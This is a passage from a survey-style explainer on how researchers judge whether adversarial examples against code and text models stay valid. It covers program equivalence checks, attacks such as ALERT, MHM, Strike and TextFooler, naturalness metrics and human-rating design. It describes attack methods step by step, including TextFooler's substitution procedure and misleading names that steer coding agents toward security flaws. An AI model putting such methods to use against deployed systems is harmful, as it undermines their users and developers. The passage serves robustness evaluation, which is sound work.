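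A *formal proof* covers every input. Typically, a program translates both versions of the code into logical formulas and searches for an input that makes them disagree. For the last row of the table, it would find −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in a 32-bit integer. The proof is only as accurate as its description of the language, the memory and any library the code calls. Loops are particularly difficult, and many tools check only a fixed number of passes, so a result for ten passes does not cover an eleventh. It is often more practical to prove that a transformation is sound and then reuse it, and Hort and colleagues suggest that a shared library of transformations should include such proofs.

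No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. Given any program P, we can write two new ones. Program A prints "done" and stops. Program B first runs P with its output hidden, then prints "done" and stops. A and B behave the same exactly when P eventually stops, so a procedure that could always decide equivalence could also decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) cites a more general theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which covers every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

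The theorem does not rule out methods that succeed on many pairs of programs and give up on the rest. For example, a function without loops that works on a fixed number of fixed-size integers has finitely many inputs, so its equivalence to another such function is decidable. Because a checker may give up on some pairs, it needs a third verdict, "not established", besides pass and fail. Before running the attack, the evaluator should decide how to count those cases.

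### How attack papers check their examples

CodeAttack (Jha and Reddy, 2023), an early attack on code models, often failed the first check in the table. It replaces influential pieces of code with alternatives that a language model suggests. The replacement may have one operator more or fewer than the original, counting brackets and semicolons as operators. In one example, the attack changes the type of a C# parameter from `byte` to `bytes`, which is not a built-in C# type. The datasets consisted of fragments that could not compile, so three people who knew the languages judged the syntax of 60 altered samples. They found it correct in 70% of the C# samples, 60% of the Java samples and 76.19% of the Python samples. The attack's reported success rates on C#-to-Java translation were between 89.3% and 98%.

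Jha and Reddy were interested in code as people read it, and compared their edits to typing errors. A tool that summarises unfinished code should perhaps cope with a stray bracket. But their samples cannot support a claim about working programs, because a quarter to two-fifths were not valid programs and nobody had checked what the rest did. They note that a model could avoid the attack by compiling its input first.

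Using a dataset of programs that can be run and tested solves much of this problem. Dipongkor and colleagues collected 4,753 solutions to LeetCode programming problems, all of which the site's automatic judge had accepted. After altering a solution, they can resubmit it to see if the judge still accepts it. They point out that earlier datasets for identifying a program's author had no tests, so researchers could not easily check that an altered program still worked.

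*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, from September 2026, uses much more extensive checks. Its attack, Strike, uses a language model to insert dead code, replace control structures and reorder statements, and then renames variables and functions. An automatic audit examines every final candidate, which counts as a success for Strike only if it passes all the rules that apply to it.

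| Type of change | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Control structures | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Statement order | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

The unverified cases are most common for control structures, where equivalence is hardest to establish from the text. The paper acknowledges that altered code can pass the audit and still behave differently. For dead code, the audit requires that the original statements stay unchanged and that new ones do not assign to existing variables, call functions or jump elsewhere. The line `int first = items[0];` satisfies these rules but still makes `tally` unsafe for an empty array. For statement order, the audit checks whether one statement sets a variable that another uses, so it would miss the link between `read_header(f)` and `read_body(f)`.

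The researchers also ran the altered code from Juliet, a suite of small C programs built to contain known vulnerabilities, which comes with a harness for running them. For each attacked function, they put the altered version back into its source file, compiled it and compared its behaviour with the original's. C does not define what happens after an illegal memory access, so a vulnerable program has no fixed output to compare. For these programs, they required the altered version to trigger the same category of failure as the original. Safe programs had to finish normally and print the same output. These checks do not establish full equivalence, but they test something close to what the true label depends on.

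About 88% of the eligible cases produced a reliable result, and of these, 98.39% to 98.78% kept their original behaviour, depending on the model under attack. Counting only the cases that kept their behaviour lowered the attack success rate by between 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points, from at least 97.83% to at least 96.35%, so invalid examples explain almost none of the attack's success. However, the sizes the paper gives for its Juliet dataset need explaining before anyone relies on these figures. The training, validation and test sets add up to 27,318 functions, exactly the size of Devign, and the test set of 2,732 also matches Devign's. If the functions came from Devign, they would have no Juliet harness to run in.

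Auto-SPT, a system by Hooda and colleagues, uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to devise a transformation and write 20 candidate programs that carry it out. The system tries the candidates on 1,000 sample programs and keeps the one with the best score. A candidate scores on a sample only if the rewritten version passes the sample's unit tests. It scores higher when a *clone detector*, a model that predicts whether two programs do the same thing, rates the original and rewritten versions as less similar. An evaluator can read the chosen program once and reuse it, which is easier than checking thousands of separate rewrites by a language model.

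The paper counts how many of 1,000 programs each transformation changed and left passing their tests. The count ranged from 11 to 840 for 20 newly invented transformations, but a program missing from the count may have been broken by the rewrite or may have had nothing to change. Reliability is easier to judge for renaming, where a tool written by people succeeded on 989 programs and a generated one on 760. If both ran on the same programs, the generated tool failed on or skipped at least 229 that it could have renamed. The generated tool did better at converting loops, succeeding on 706 programs against 621.

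The attack then combines transformations over ten rounds. It tries up to 920 candidates per program, discards those that fail the unit tests and keeps those the clone detector rates least similar to the original. Against one detector, the average distance between original and altered programs reached 0.947 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.243 for transformations from earlier work. Some of that gain may come from changes in behaviour that the tests missed. A good clone detector should rate a program with changed behaviour as different, so the search would favour such programs, much as the raw success rate penalised Detector A for spotting real changes. Comparing the final programs with the originals on newly generated inputs would measure this effect.

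### Language models as writers and checkers of rewrites

Strike has its language model make small, tightly specified edits and then filters the results. Models that rewrite whole programs make far more mistakes. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, the share of rewrites that changed behaviour ranged from 18.58% for GPT-4o to 35.14% for Codestral, even though the models were instructed to return the code unchanged if they could not improve it safely. About 26% of rewrites were faulty whether the goal was to simplify the code or speed it up.

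These percentages leave out 830 of the 4,368 rewrites, which failed to compile or ran out of time. A loop that hangs, like the one in `tally`, would therefore not have counted as a fault. If all 830 were broken, the overall share of faulty rewrites would be about 40% instead of 26%. But all six models are well behind the current best, so the figures probably overstate the error rate of rewrites made today. An evaluator who uses a newer model should measure its error rate on a sample from the evaluation itself.

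Language models can also check whether two programs are equivalent. *EquiBench* (2025) proposes this task as a test of how well a model reasons about programs, because it requires considering all possible inputs. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) applied up to seven transformations in a row and found the models it tested unreliable at the task. The best model in SCRBench, by contrast, was almost always right about short Python programs. That is accurate enough to be useful for screening, but the faults left after compiling and testing are subtle, and a function in a large project may depend on code that the checker is not given.

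An evaluator can use a language model to help check whether two versions of the code are equivalent without trusting its verdict. The evaluator asks the model for a legal input on which the versions would behave differently, then runs both on it. For the `i <= count - 1` version of `tally`, a capable model should suggest an empty array. Any difference in behavior shows that the rewrite is invalid, even if the model is generally unreliable, but matching behavior rules out only that one input.

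## Altered code that works but that nobody would write

A renamed program can pass all of those checks and still look unlike anything a programmer would write. Yang and colleagues, who designed the renaming attack ALERT, argue that this disqualifies it. They point out that machines run code but people also read its names, and they want an alteration to preserve the code's meaning for both. They call this the naturalness requirement. Their practical reason is code review, and they cite a finding that reviewers in the Eclipse and Mozilla projects rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or breaches of coding conventions. That reason applies only where somebody reviews the code, but the requirement has shaped how researchers design and judge attacks on code models.

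### How ALERT and MHM choose names

MHM, the older attack, picks names at random from a large fixed list. After trying a name, it uses the model's answer and confidence to decide whether to keep the change. In one function, MHM renamed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT renamed it to `queue`.

ALERT gets its names from CodeBERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden pieces of code. ALERT splits a name such as `index2dict` into `index`, `2` and `dict`, hides the pieces, and has CodeBERT suggest others that fit the surrounding code. This gives 60 candidates for each place the variable occurs. ALERT then compares *embeddings*, the lists of numbers CodeBERT uses to represent pieces of code in context, and keeps the 30 candidates closest to the original name. It discards reserved words and names that the program already uses.

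CodeBERT's suggestions only approximate human judgment, so Yang and colleagues also had four programmers rate altered versions of the same 100 short C functions. The programmers did not know which attack had produced which version. They rated their agreement with the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5. ALERT averaged 3.95. The paper gives MHM's average as 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results, both well below ALERT's.

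The statement combines two questions, since a name can look natural but mean something different from the one it replaced. The raters also saw each original beside the altered version, with the changed names highlighted. A reviewer of new code has no original to compare it with, so the ratings don't show how often an altered function would pass review.

Yang and colleagues also ran MHM with ALERT's list of names in place of its own. The raters scored the resulting code only slightly below ALERT's, which suggests that MHM's code had looked odd because of the names rather than the search method. When both attacks used the same list, ALERT fooled a CodeBERT vulnerability detector on 53.62% of functions, compared with 35.66% for MHM.

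*HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair faulty programs, adopts ALERT's way of choosing names but renames only one variable, parameter or method per program to limit the size of the change.

### Five attacks on three models

When Du and colleagues let MHM use its own random names, it was far more successful than ALERT. They tested five attacks on three models (CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART) and three tasks: clone detection, vulnerability detection and summarising code in English. In total, they attacked more than 150,000 programs and sent the models over 100 million queries.

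The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | What it changes | Clones | Vulnerabilities | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Names, at random | 45.6 | 37.3 | 90.6 | 57.83 |
| WIR-Random | Names, at random, most influential first | 33.6 | 17.8 | 64.9 | 38.77 |
| ACCENT | Names, choosing similar ones | 32.3 | 30.4 | 46.6 | 36.40 |
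| ALERT | Names, choosing ones that fit the context | 10.1 | 8.8 | 42.2 | 20.32 |
| StyleTransfer | Loops, conditions, statement order, added code | 0.5 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 12.12 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the more effective name-replacing attacks generally produce less natural code. MHM and WIR-Random had the highest average success rates and did worst on most of the study's quality measures. But against PLBART, ACCENT beat MHM at both clone and vulnerability detection. The overall averages also depend heavily on summarisation, where a success means something different. Without that task, ACCENT has a higher average than WIR-Random (31.3% to 25.7%), and the style changes match ALERT.

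They did not test their suggestion that out-of-distribution inputs are "a potential reason" for MHM's success. A simpler possible explanation is that MHM had more names to try. It drew up to 30 new names in each of up to 100 rounds, while ALERT kept recombining the same short lists. An attack with more options will find more failures even if none of its names is especially strange.

Comparing the two papers gives a rough idea of how much the choice of names matters. Both teams attacked a CodeBERT clone detector, using the same filtered data. MHM succeeded on 20.05% of inputs when Yang and colleagues restricted it to ALERT's names, and on 47.13% when Du and colleagues let it use any name on its list. But ALERT's success rate was 27.79% in the first paper and 14.48% in the second, even though Du and colleagues took ALERT's settings from its original paper. Some of the difference in MHM's rate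 may therefore come from how each team trained the detector or ran the attack.

Changing the dataset can make an even larger difference. ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT on vulnerability detection was 53.62% in one paper and 4.23% in the other. A success rate for ALERT means little without the accuracy of the model it attacked. The first detector was right on only 63.76% of unaltered functions from real C projects, and the second on 98.70% of a synthetic Java test suite.

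### Measuring the quality of altered code

Du and colleagues judged the quality of the altered code with four measures:

- The *identifier change rate* is the share of names in the code that the attack changed.
- The *token change rate* is the share of all tokens that changed, where a token is a name, keyword, number or symbol.
- The *edit distance* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the old tokens into the new ones.
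- The *embedding similarity* compares CodeBERT's embeddings of the two versions, and is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Low values of the first three and a high value of the fourth are supposed to indicate good adversarial code. A simple test is to apply the first three to the safe array function from the opening section, which has four names (`get`, `items`, `count` and `i`) and 31 tokens.

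| Change | Identifier change rate | Token change rate | Edit distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `items` to `values` | 25% | 6.5% | 10 | Natural and still safe |
| `items` to `itemz` | 25% | 6.5% | 2 | Odd but still safe |
| `<` to `<=` | 0% | 3.2% | 1 | Natural but now vulnerable |

All three measures give the best score to the edit that makes the function vulnerable. Edit distance also scores a misspelling better than an ordinary synonym. The measures show how much the text changed, which can be useful, but they don't detect odd names or a change in the true label.

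Embedding similarity is meant to capture meaning, but its use here is circular because CodeBERT both computes the score and is one of the three attacked models. When an attack on CodeBERT succeeds, a version of CodeBERT trained for the task has produced different outputs for two programs that behave identically, which is a reason to doubt its representation of them. The score also favours ALERT, which selects names by the similarity of their CodeBERT embeddings, so ALERT's good result on this measure partly reflects how it was built.

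The scores also barely vary. Average similarity was 0.9701 for attacks on CodeGPT, 0.9716 for CodeBERT and 0.9715 for PLBART. Du and colleagues report the differences as statistically significant, but with thousands of examples even a difference of 0.0015 can be significant. There is no evidence that a reader would notice it. They also present their own attack, BeamAttack, as improving on ALERT, with an average of 0.9871 against 0.9861. To interpret such numbers, an evaluator would need reference points, such as the score for two unrelated functions or for two programmers' versions of the same function.

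*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* still uses the measure, while noting that attacks which only change names naturally score high on it. It adds human ratings, based on ten programs per task and one altered version from each attack. Asgari and colleagues ask researchers to measure naturalness, readability and the share of altered programs that compile. Reporting these separately makes sense.

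Human ratings depend on the question too. *NatGVD* showed its rewrites to ten people with a background in computing, and all of them found the code natural. But for two of the rewrites, splitting a condition and turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop, four of the ten had seen others write that way but would not do so themselves. Code that people would not write themselves can therefore still look normal in a project, which is what matters for getting past a reviewer.

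*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024) used human judgments to sort code rewrites into natural and unnatural ones. It calls changed predictions on unnatural rewrites "false alarms", a term that fits only if the claim being tested is about everyday code. The false alarm rate ranged from 21.5% to 28.1%, depending on the repair tool.

### When identical behaviour does not fix the right answer

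Unlike a verdict on vulnerability, a good summary depends on what the function is for, and often only the names reveal that. Suppose a dataset contains this Python function, with the reference summary "Calculates total price including tax":

```python
def total_price(prices, tax):
    return sum(prices) * (1 + tax)
```

An attack renames everything in it:

```python
def closing_balance(deposits, interest):
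    return sum(deposits) * (1 + interest)
```

The two functions return the same number for the same inputs, but a programmer who saw only the second might well write "Adds interest to a sum of deposits". A model that gave this answer would have performed the task correctly. If the names were `f`, `a` and `b`, "Multiplies a list's sum by one plus a rate" would be accurate and about as good a description as anyone could give.

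Du and colleagues would count both answers as successful attacks. They score summaries with BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference, and record a success when the score is zero. Neither answer shares a word with the reference. The scores also had little room to fall, because the models averaged only 15 to 19 out of 100 on unaltered code. This may partly explain why summarisation looked so much less robust than the other two tasks.

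Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They let MHM change at most three names, chosen from those of the function and its parameters. Against CodeBERT, this succeeded on 88.81% of summaries but only 19.81% of vulnerability judgments. A function's name is often the best clue to its purpose, so removing it takes away information needed for summarizing. But random names rarely suggest a coherent new purpose, and many of the new summaries were probably wrong by any standard. A BLEU score of zero does not distinguish these from summaries that are merely different.

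Predicting a function's name raises the same difficulty, though some errors are still clear. If a model names a sorting function "contains" because one variable was renamed `ttypes`, the answer is wrong, since the code still visibly sorts. For either task, the evaluator can show the altered code to a judge who has never seen the original, and count the attack as successful only if the judge finds that the model's answer misdescribes that code.

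Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a program from its style, including its choice of names. Yang and colleagues used ALERT to attack models trained to distinguish 70 entrants in a programming contest. It succeeded on 35.78% of files against CodeBERT and 61.47% against GraphCodeBERT, a related model. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, raised the success rate against GraphCodeBERT to 84.1%. Their attack finds code patterns associated with the model's prediction of a particular author and inserts them as dead code.

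The labelled author still wrote the original file, so these are valid examples if the claim is that programmers can hide their identity from the classifier. They are much weaker evidence that the classifier is bad at recognising style, because the attack has removed some of the author's habits and added code in someone else's style. After enough changes, the file would no longer contain the evidence that even an expert would need to identify the author.

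Requiring identical behaviour can also be too strict. If the task is to infer a variable's type, replacing the number 3 with 7 may change what the program returns, but the variable is still an integer. Asgari and colleagues note that researchers have used such changes to test type inference.

### Newer models given missing or misleading names

CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART date from 2020 and 2021, and their results are a poor guide to current models. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the names in code still affect much stronger models, but the size of the effect depends on the task.

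Removing names from code worsens models' summaries most when the names showed what the code was for. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, removed meaningful names from Python classes and had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, score models' summaries of the code out of 100. GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and those of DeepSeek V3 from 87.7 to 76.7. Given a Minesweeper game without its names, GPT-4o described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game. Scores hardly changed on solutions to programming contests, where the original names were mostly one or two letters long. GPT-4o compared every summary with a reference for the original code, so the drop reflects both the models' mistakes and the loss of information from the renaming.

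Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, acknowledge this problem and offer a way to avoid it. They replaced the names in a function with names borrowed from an unrelated one, then had models choose between descriptions of the two functions. This is fairer than asking for an open-ended summary, because the code normally contradicts one of the two options. GPT-4o-mini was right 98.98% of the time with either the original names or placeholders such as `var0`, and 76.11% of the time with the borrowed names.

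Shen and colleagues also tested type inference on 317 variables whose types were clear from the surrounding code. Renaming each variable changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This test was gentler because every other name stayed the same. The models in both experiments were old by 2026.

Predicting a program's output is a cleaner test, because running the program gives the correct answer whatever its variables are called. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, replaced the names in short Python functions with common names drawn at random from real projects, so each name was ordinary but unlikely to suit its new place. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 98.37%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99.24% to 75.75%.

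GPT-5.2's near-perfect score seems to depend on the exact form of the benchmark rather than on names alone. Its accuracy also fell to 79.61% when Spiess and colleagues changed only the inputs, and to 76.17% when they kept the original programs and inputs but added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. Memorised answers could explain this, and Le and colleagues found signs of memorisation in GPT-4o. When they gave it contest programs with new inputs, it returned the answer for the old input in 13 cases with the original names but in only 2 with misleading ones. An evaluator who changes names should therefore also run a control that keeps the names and changes something else.

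Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave small open models the output-prediction problems that an earlier study had given to 50 undergraduates. The students were right on 40.46% of problems with the original names, 38.68% with meaningless names and 38.02% with misleading ones. The best model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 63.8%, 64.2% and 51.8%. Misleading names lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points and the students' by about 2, so it is hard to excuse the model's errors by saying that the altered code would confuse anyone. The student averages hide large differences by experience, though with so few students some of those may be due to chance.

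Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, found that altering Java programs without changing their behavior lowered mid-sized open models' scores at predicting the programs' output by 5.7 to 12.5 points. These figures average the effects of renaming and three kinds of structural change, so they don't show how much renaming contributed.

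Misleading names also affect coding tools in practice. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. *NameTrap* (2026) found that attempts to steer six coding agents towards security flaws succeeded 31.1% of the time with misleading names, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones.

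This seems to reverse the result of Du and colleagues, whose most effective attack used random names. But MHM keeps trying random names until the model fails, whereas *NameTrap* used random names as a comparison condition, without searching for ones that worked. Misleading names also aren't always the most harmful. When Le and colleagues tested output prediction, strings of look-alike characters did the most damage in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. Still, a naturalness check that only tests whether each name looks like something a programmer would type could reject those strings and accept the misleading names. To catch both, it has to test whether the name describes what the code does.

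## Checking that altered text keeps its meaning

An evaluator can run a program to see what it does, but to find out whether an altered film review still means the same thing, they have to ask people or use software that approximates people's judgment. Both methods can give misleading results.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a good example. A classifier correctly labelled the review "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" as negative. When an attack changed "hardly" to "just", the classifier switched to positive, which counted as a successful attack. But "just memorable" is faint praise, so the new label may well have been correct.

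### How word-substitution attacks work

The attack was TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed to replace words with near-synonyms until a model changes its answer. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn, measure how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls, and rank the words by that effect.
2. For the top-ranked word, collect up to 50 replacements with similar *word vectors*, which are embeddings of single words.
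3. Discard replacements that are a different part of speech.
4. Try each remaining replacement in the text, and discard it if the text's embedding changes too much.
5. If any replacement changes the model's answer, choose the one that keeps the text most similar and stop. Otherwise, keep the swap that lowers the model's confidence most and go on to the next word.

The published pseudocode compares each new version with the text as altered so far, not with the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up.

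TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a 2018 language model, from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews. BERT is far weaker than current models, so studies of TextFooler are now more useful for what they show about checking whether altered text keeps its meaning.

Other attacks find replacements differently. PWWS looks them up in WordNet, a database of English synonyms, and BERT-Attack has BERT suggest words that fit the context. Most attacks then apply some of these automatic checks:

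| Check | What it measures | A change it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word-vector similarity | Whether two words are generally used alike | "kid" to "girl" |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | Whether two texts are about much the same thing | "24 = 2p" to "24 = 3p" |
| Grammar checker | Whether the text breaks known rules | "hardly" to "just" |
| Edit limit | How many words or characters changed | "implicit" to "explicit" |

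Changing "kid" to "girl" rarely affects whether a film review is positive, but it can change the correct answer when a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues found this swap in such a task. If a kid is running, it doesn't follow that a girl is running.

The equations come from *SECA* (2025), where Liang, Peng and colleagues point out that a similarity measure would rate the two questions as close even though their answers are 12 and 8. The last example comes from *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models as peer reviewers and still uses the older attacks. One of these, BERT-Attack, changed a paper's claim about "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery".

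Many of the supposed synonyms do not mean the same as the words they replace. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word substitutions that PWWS made in news stories. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. Another 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word, as if "I highly recommend it" became "I highly urge it". Word vectors did no better, since on average only about 1.2 of the 30 nearest candidates were synonyms in any sense.

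These figures don't mean that four-fifths of the altered stories were invalid. Chiang and Lee relied on software to identify each word's sense, and readers may accept replacements that WordNet doesn't list. A story about football can also contain several bad swaps and still clearly belong under sport.

### Stricter limits on TextFooler

Morris and colleagues sort the rules for altered text into four constraints:

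- *Semantics*: the text keeps its meaning.
- *Grammaticality*: the change adds no grammatical errors.
- *Overlap*: the text still shares most of its characters or words with the original.
- *Non-suspicion*: the text doesn't look altered.

The threat model determines which of these apply. An altered text can keep its meaning and still need a new label. For example, if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's, changing "why" to "wherefore" changes the correct label.

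Morris and colleagues took 100 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The workers rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 to 5, and the researchers required an average of at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack, an older attack, averaged 2.70. In a separate test of whether altered text looked suspicious, people judged 57% of TextFooler's altered film reviews to be computer-altered, but also 18.6% of the untouched ones.

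They then looked for settings that would satisfy the raters. Based on ratings of word pairs, they required a word-vector similarity of at least 0.9. They generated examples at five levels of sentence similarity and chose 0.98, where people on average agreed that the meaning was preserved. They also added a grammar checker.

| | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Business reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
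| Meaning rating, original settings | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.05 |
| Meaning rating, stricter settings | 4.18 | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Attack success rate, original settings | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| Attack success rate, stricter settings | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |

The stricter settings also block harmless changes, so more than about one in eight of TextFooler's successes on short film reviews may have been valid. In one negative review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film". The review is still negative, but the stricter attack found no way to fool the model on it. An average rating of 4 also leaves room for individual examples that changed the meaning. The 10.6% is therefore the success rate of an attack limited to very close substitutes.

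The thresholds also don't automatically carry over to other sentence encoders. Morris and colleagues used a different encoder from TextFooler's, and a threshold of 0.98 may be much stricter on one encoder than on another.

On short film reviews, the word-vector threshold limited the attack most. Removing it alone raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% when only the sentence threshold was removed and 11.6% when only the grammar checker was removed. The original attack had introduced grammatical errors into 28.3% of these reviews, but with the similarity thresholds in place, few successes depended on bad grammar.

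The constraints also explain why TextFooler had seemed better than GeneticAttack. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate, but their attack had looser rules as well as a different search method. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same rules, and GeneticAttack's won each time, by 95.0% to 91.1% with TextFooler's rules and by 12.0% to 10.6% with the stricter ones. It was much slower, averaging 4,432 queries under the stricter rules compared with 27 for TextFooler's. (The 91.1% appears to come from a new run, while the 86.6% in the table matches the accuracies that Jin and colleagues had published.)

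Researchers also add adversarial examples to a model's training data to try to make it more robust. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to a training set of 9,595 film reviews, and the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell. Adding 825 examples from the stricter attack instead raised accuracy slightly. Wrong labels could explain the fall, but so could the number of added examples, since the TextFooler set was nine times as large. Neither set made the model noticeably harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had found that such training did improve robustness, but this may have been due to chance, since results varied considerably between training runs.

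### What the 90% figure in AdvGLUE means

To build Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), Wang and colleagues had five people label each altered example that had passed the automatic filters. They kept an example only if at least four of the five gave it the original label.

The *curated attack success rate* counts only examples that pass every filter, automatic and human. The *filter rate* is the share of successes that the filters remove:

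filter rate = 1 − curated attack success rate / raw attack success rate

For TextFooler on film reviews, this is 1 − 8.97/95.38, or about 91%. That matches the abstract's figure of around 90%, but most of the removals had nothing to do with validity. Here is what happened to every 100 successes of TextFooler and TextBugger, an attack that introduces typing errors:

| Outcome | TextFooler | TextBugger |
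|---|---|---|
| Removed for failing to fool two other models | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Removed for changing more than 15% of words | 11.1 | 22.4 |
| Removed because fewer than four people agreed | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Removed because people agreed on another label | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Kept | 9.4 | 10.0 |

About three-quarters of TextFooler's successes never reached the annotators, so the curated rate is not a valid attack success rate.

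The two filter rates are almost identical, but people rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw and 22% of the TextBugger ones. Readers can usually work out a misspelled word, but a bad synonym may change the meaning of the text.

The 63% is not a reliable estimate for all of TextFooler's successes. If a swap really turns a positive review into a negative one, every good model should change its answer, so requiring examples to fool other models favours those whose correct label has changed. The limit on changed words probably makes such examples less common in the sample.

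The four-out-of-five rule is also strict. Individual annotators were right on 89.2% of unaltered film reviews. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of those reviews would fail the rule. On one sentence-pair task, where individual accuracy was 80.4%, about a quarter of the unaltered examples would fail. Evaluators who use such a rule should also apply it to the original texts to see how many it rejects.

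### Comparing people's labels with and without the attack

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* includes that comparison. Its 378 participants each labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative, and none saw two versions of the same review. The altered reviews came from nine word-substitution attacks. Participants' labels matched the dataset's for 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

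People disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the original texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28.14% error on altered texts. The paper attributes the whole error to the attacks.

Even that gap is hard to convert into a share of invalid examples. It could arise if the attacks reversed the true label of about 22% of the texts and left the rest as clear as the originals, or if they garbled about 44% so badly that people guessed. The results can't distinguish these cases because the questionnaire offered only "positive" and "negative", without a "can't tell" option that would have helped.

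Results also differed greatly between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, which both use language models to suggest words, people gave the dataset's label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. For TextFooler, they did so 85.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for the original texts. The marks in the paper's results table suggest the opposite, but its text and percentages support this reading. With roughly 210 answers per attack, the test could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

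TextFooler therefore appears to fail badly in two studies and do well in a third:

| Study | What the study tested | TextFooler's result |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Whether people agree that the changes preserve the meaning | 3.28 out of 5, below the threshold of 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether an example fools other models, changes few words and keeps its label by a strong majority | 9.4% of successes on film reviews pass |
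| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | Whether people give the altered text the dataset's label | 85.9%, compared with 88.78% for unaltered texts |

The studies used different samples and settings, but all three results could be right even if they had used the same examples. In one positive review, TextFooler changed "mildly entertaining" to "marginally comical". A careful reader would say the meaning had changed, but would probably still call the review positive. Whether the example entered AdvGLUE would also depend on how two other models classified it.

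For the attack success rate of a sentiment classifier, it matters most that the altered text keeps its correct label. A translation system has to convey everything in the text, so a change in meaning usually changes the correct translation.

### How to word the questions

Jin and colleagues asked judges whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar. On short film reviews, TextFooler scored 0.91 out of 1. When Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, it scored 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 59% of the way up. The examples and judges were also different, but the wording of the question probably contributed to the lower score. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

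Human judges also need to see the words in context. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers gave PWWS and TextFooler similar scores when they judged pairs of words without the surrounding text. PWWS's score fell when the workers saw that text, because its synonyms often had the wrong sense.

Researchers can also misread the answers to their own questions. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* reports that grammatical errors did not make people more suspicious. According to the paper, people called 44.6% of texts with errors computer-altered, compared with 73.0% of texts without errors. But the questionnaire asked "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" meant there were no errors. If the paper's "yes" and "no" are the answers to that question, the two percentages are swapped and people were more suspicious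 of texts with errors, which is much less surprising.

The same mix-up would also explain why BERT-Attack appears to have had the fewest grammatical errors of the nine attacks when people saw the altered text alone, but the most new errors when they saw the original beside it.

A better procedure for a sentiment classifier has two stages. The evaluator first shows each person a mixture of altered and unaltered reviews, never two versions of the same one, and asks:

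> Is this review positive or negative overall? Positive / Negative / Can't tell

Only after recording the answer does the evaluator show the original beside the altered text, with the differences highlighted, and ask:

> Do the changes preserve the meaning of the original? Yes / No / Not sure

Answers to the first question show whether the example is valid for this task. Answers to the second help explain why people disagreed and can show whether the example might be reused for another task. A few easy texts with known answers will identify people who are not paying attention.

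One judge per example is rarely enough. In the survey by Morris and colleagues, on average only about half the people chose the most common answer on the five-point scale. Some of the disagreement was only between "agree" and "strongly agree", but a single rating still depends considerably on the rater.

### Attacks written by language models

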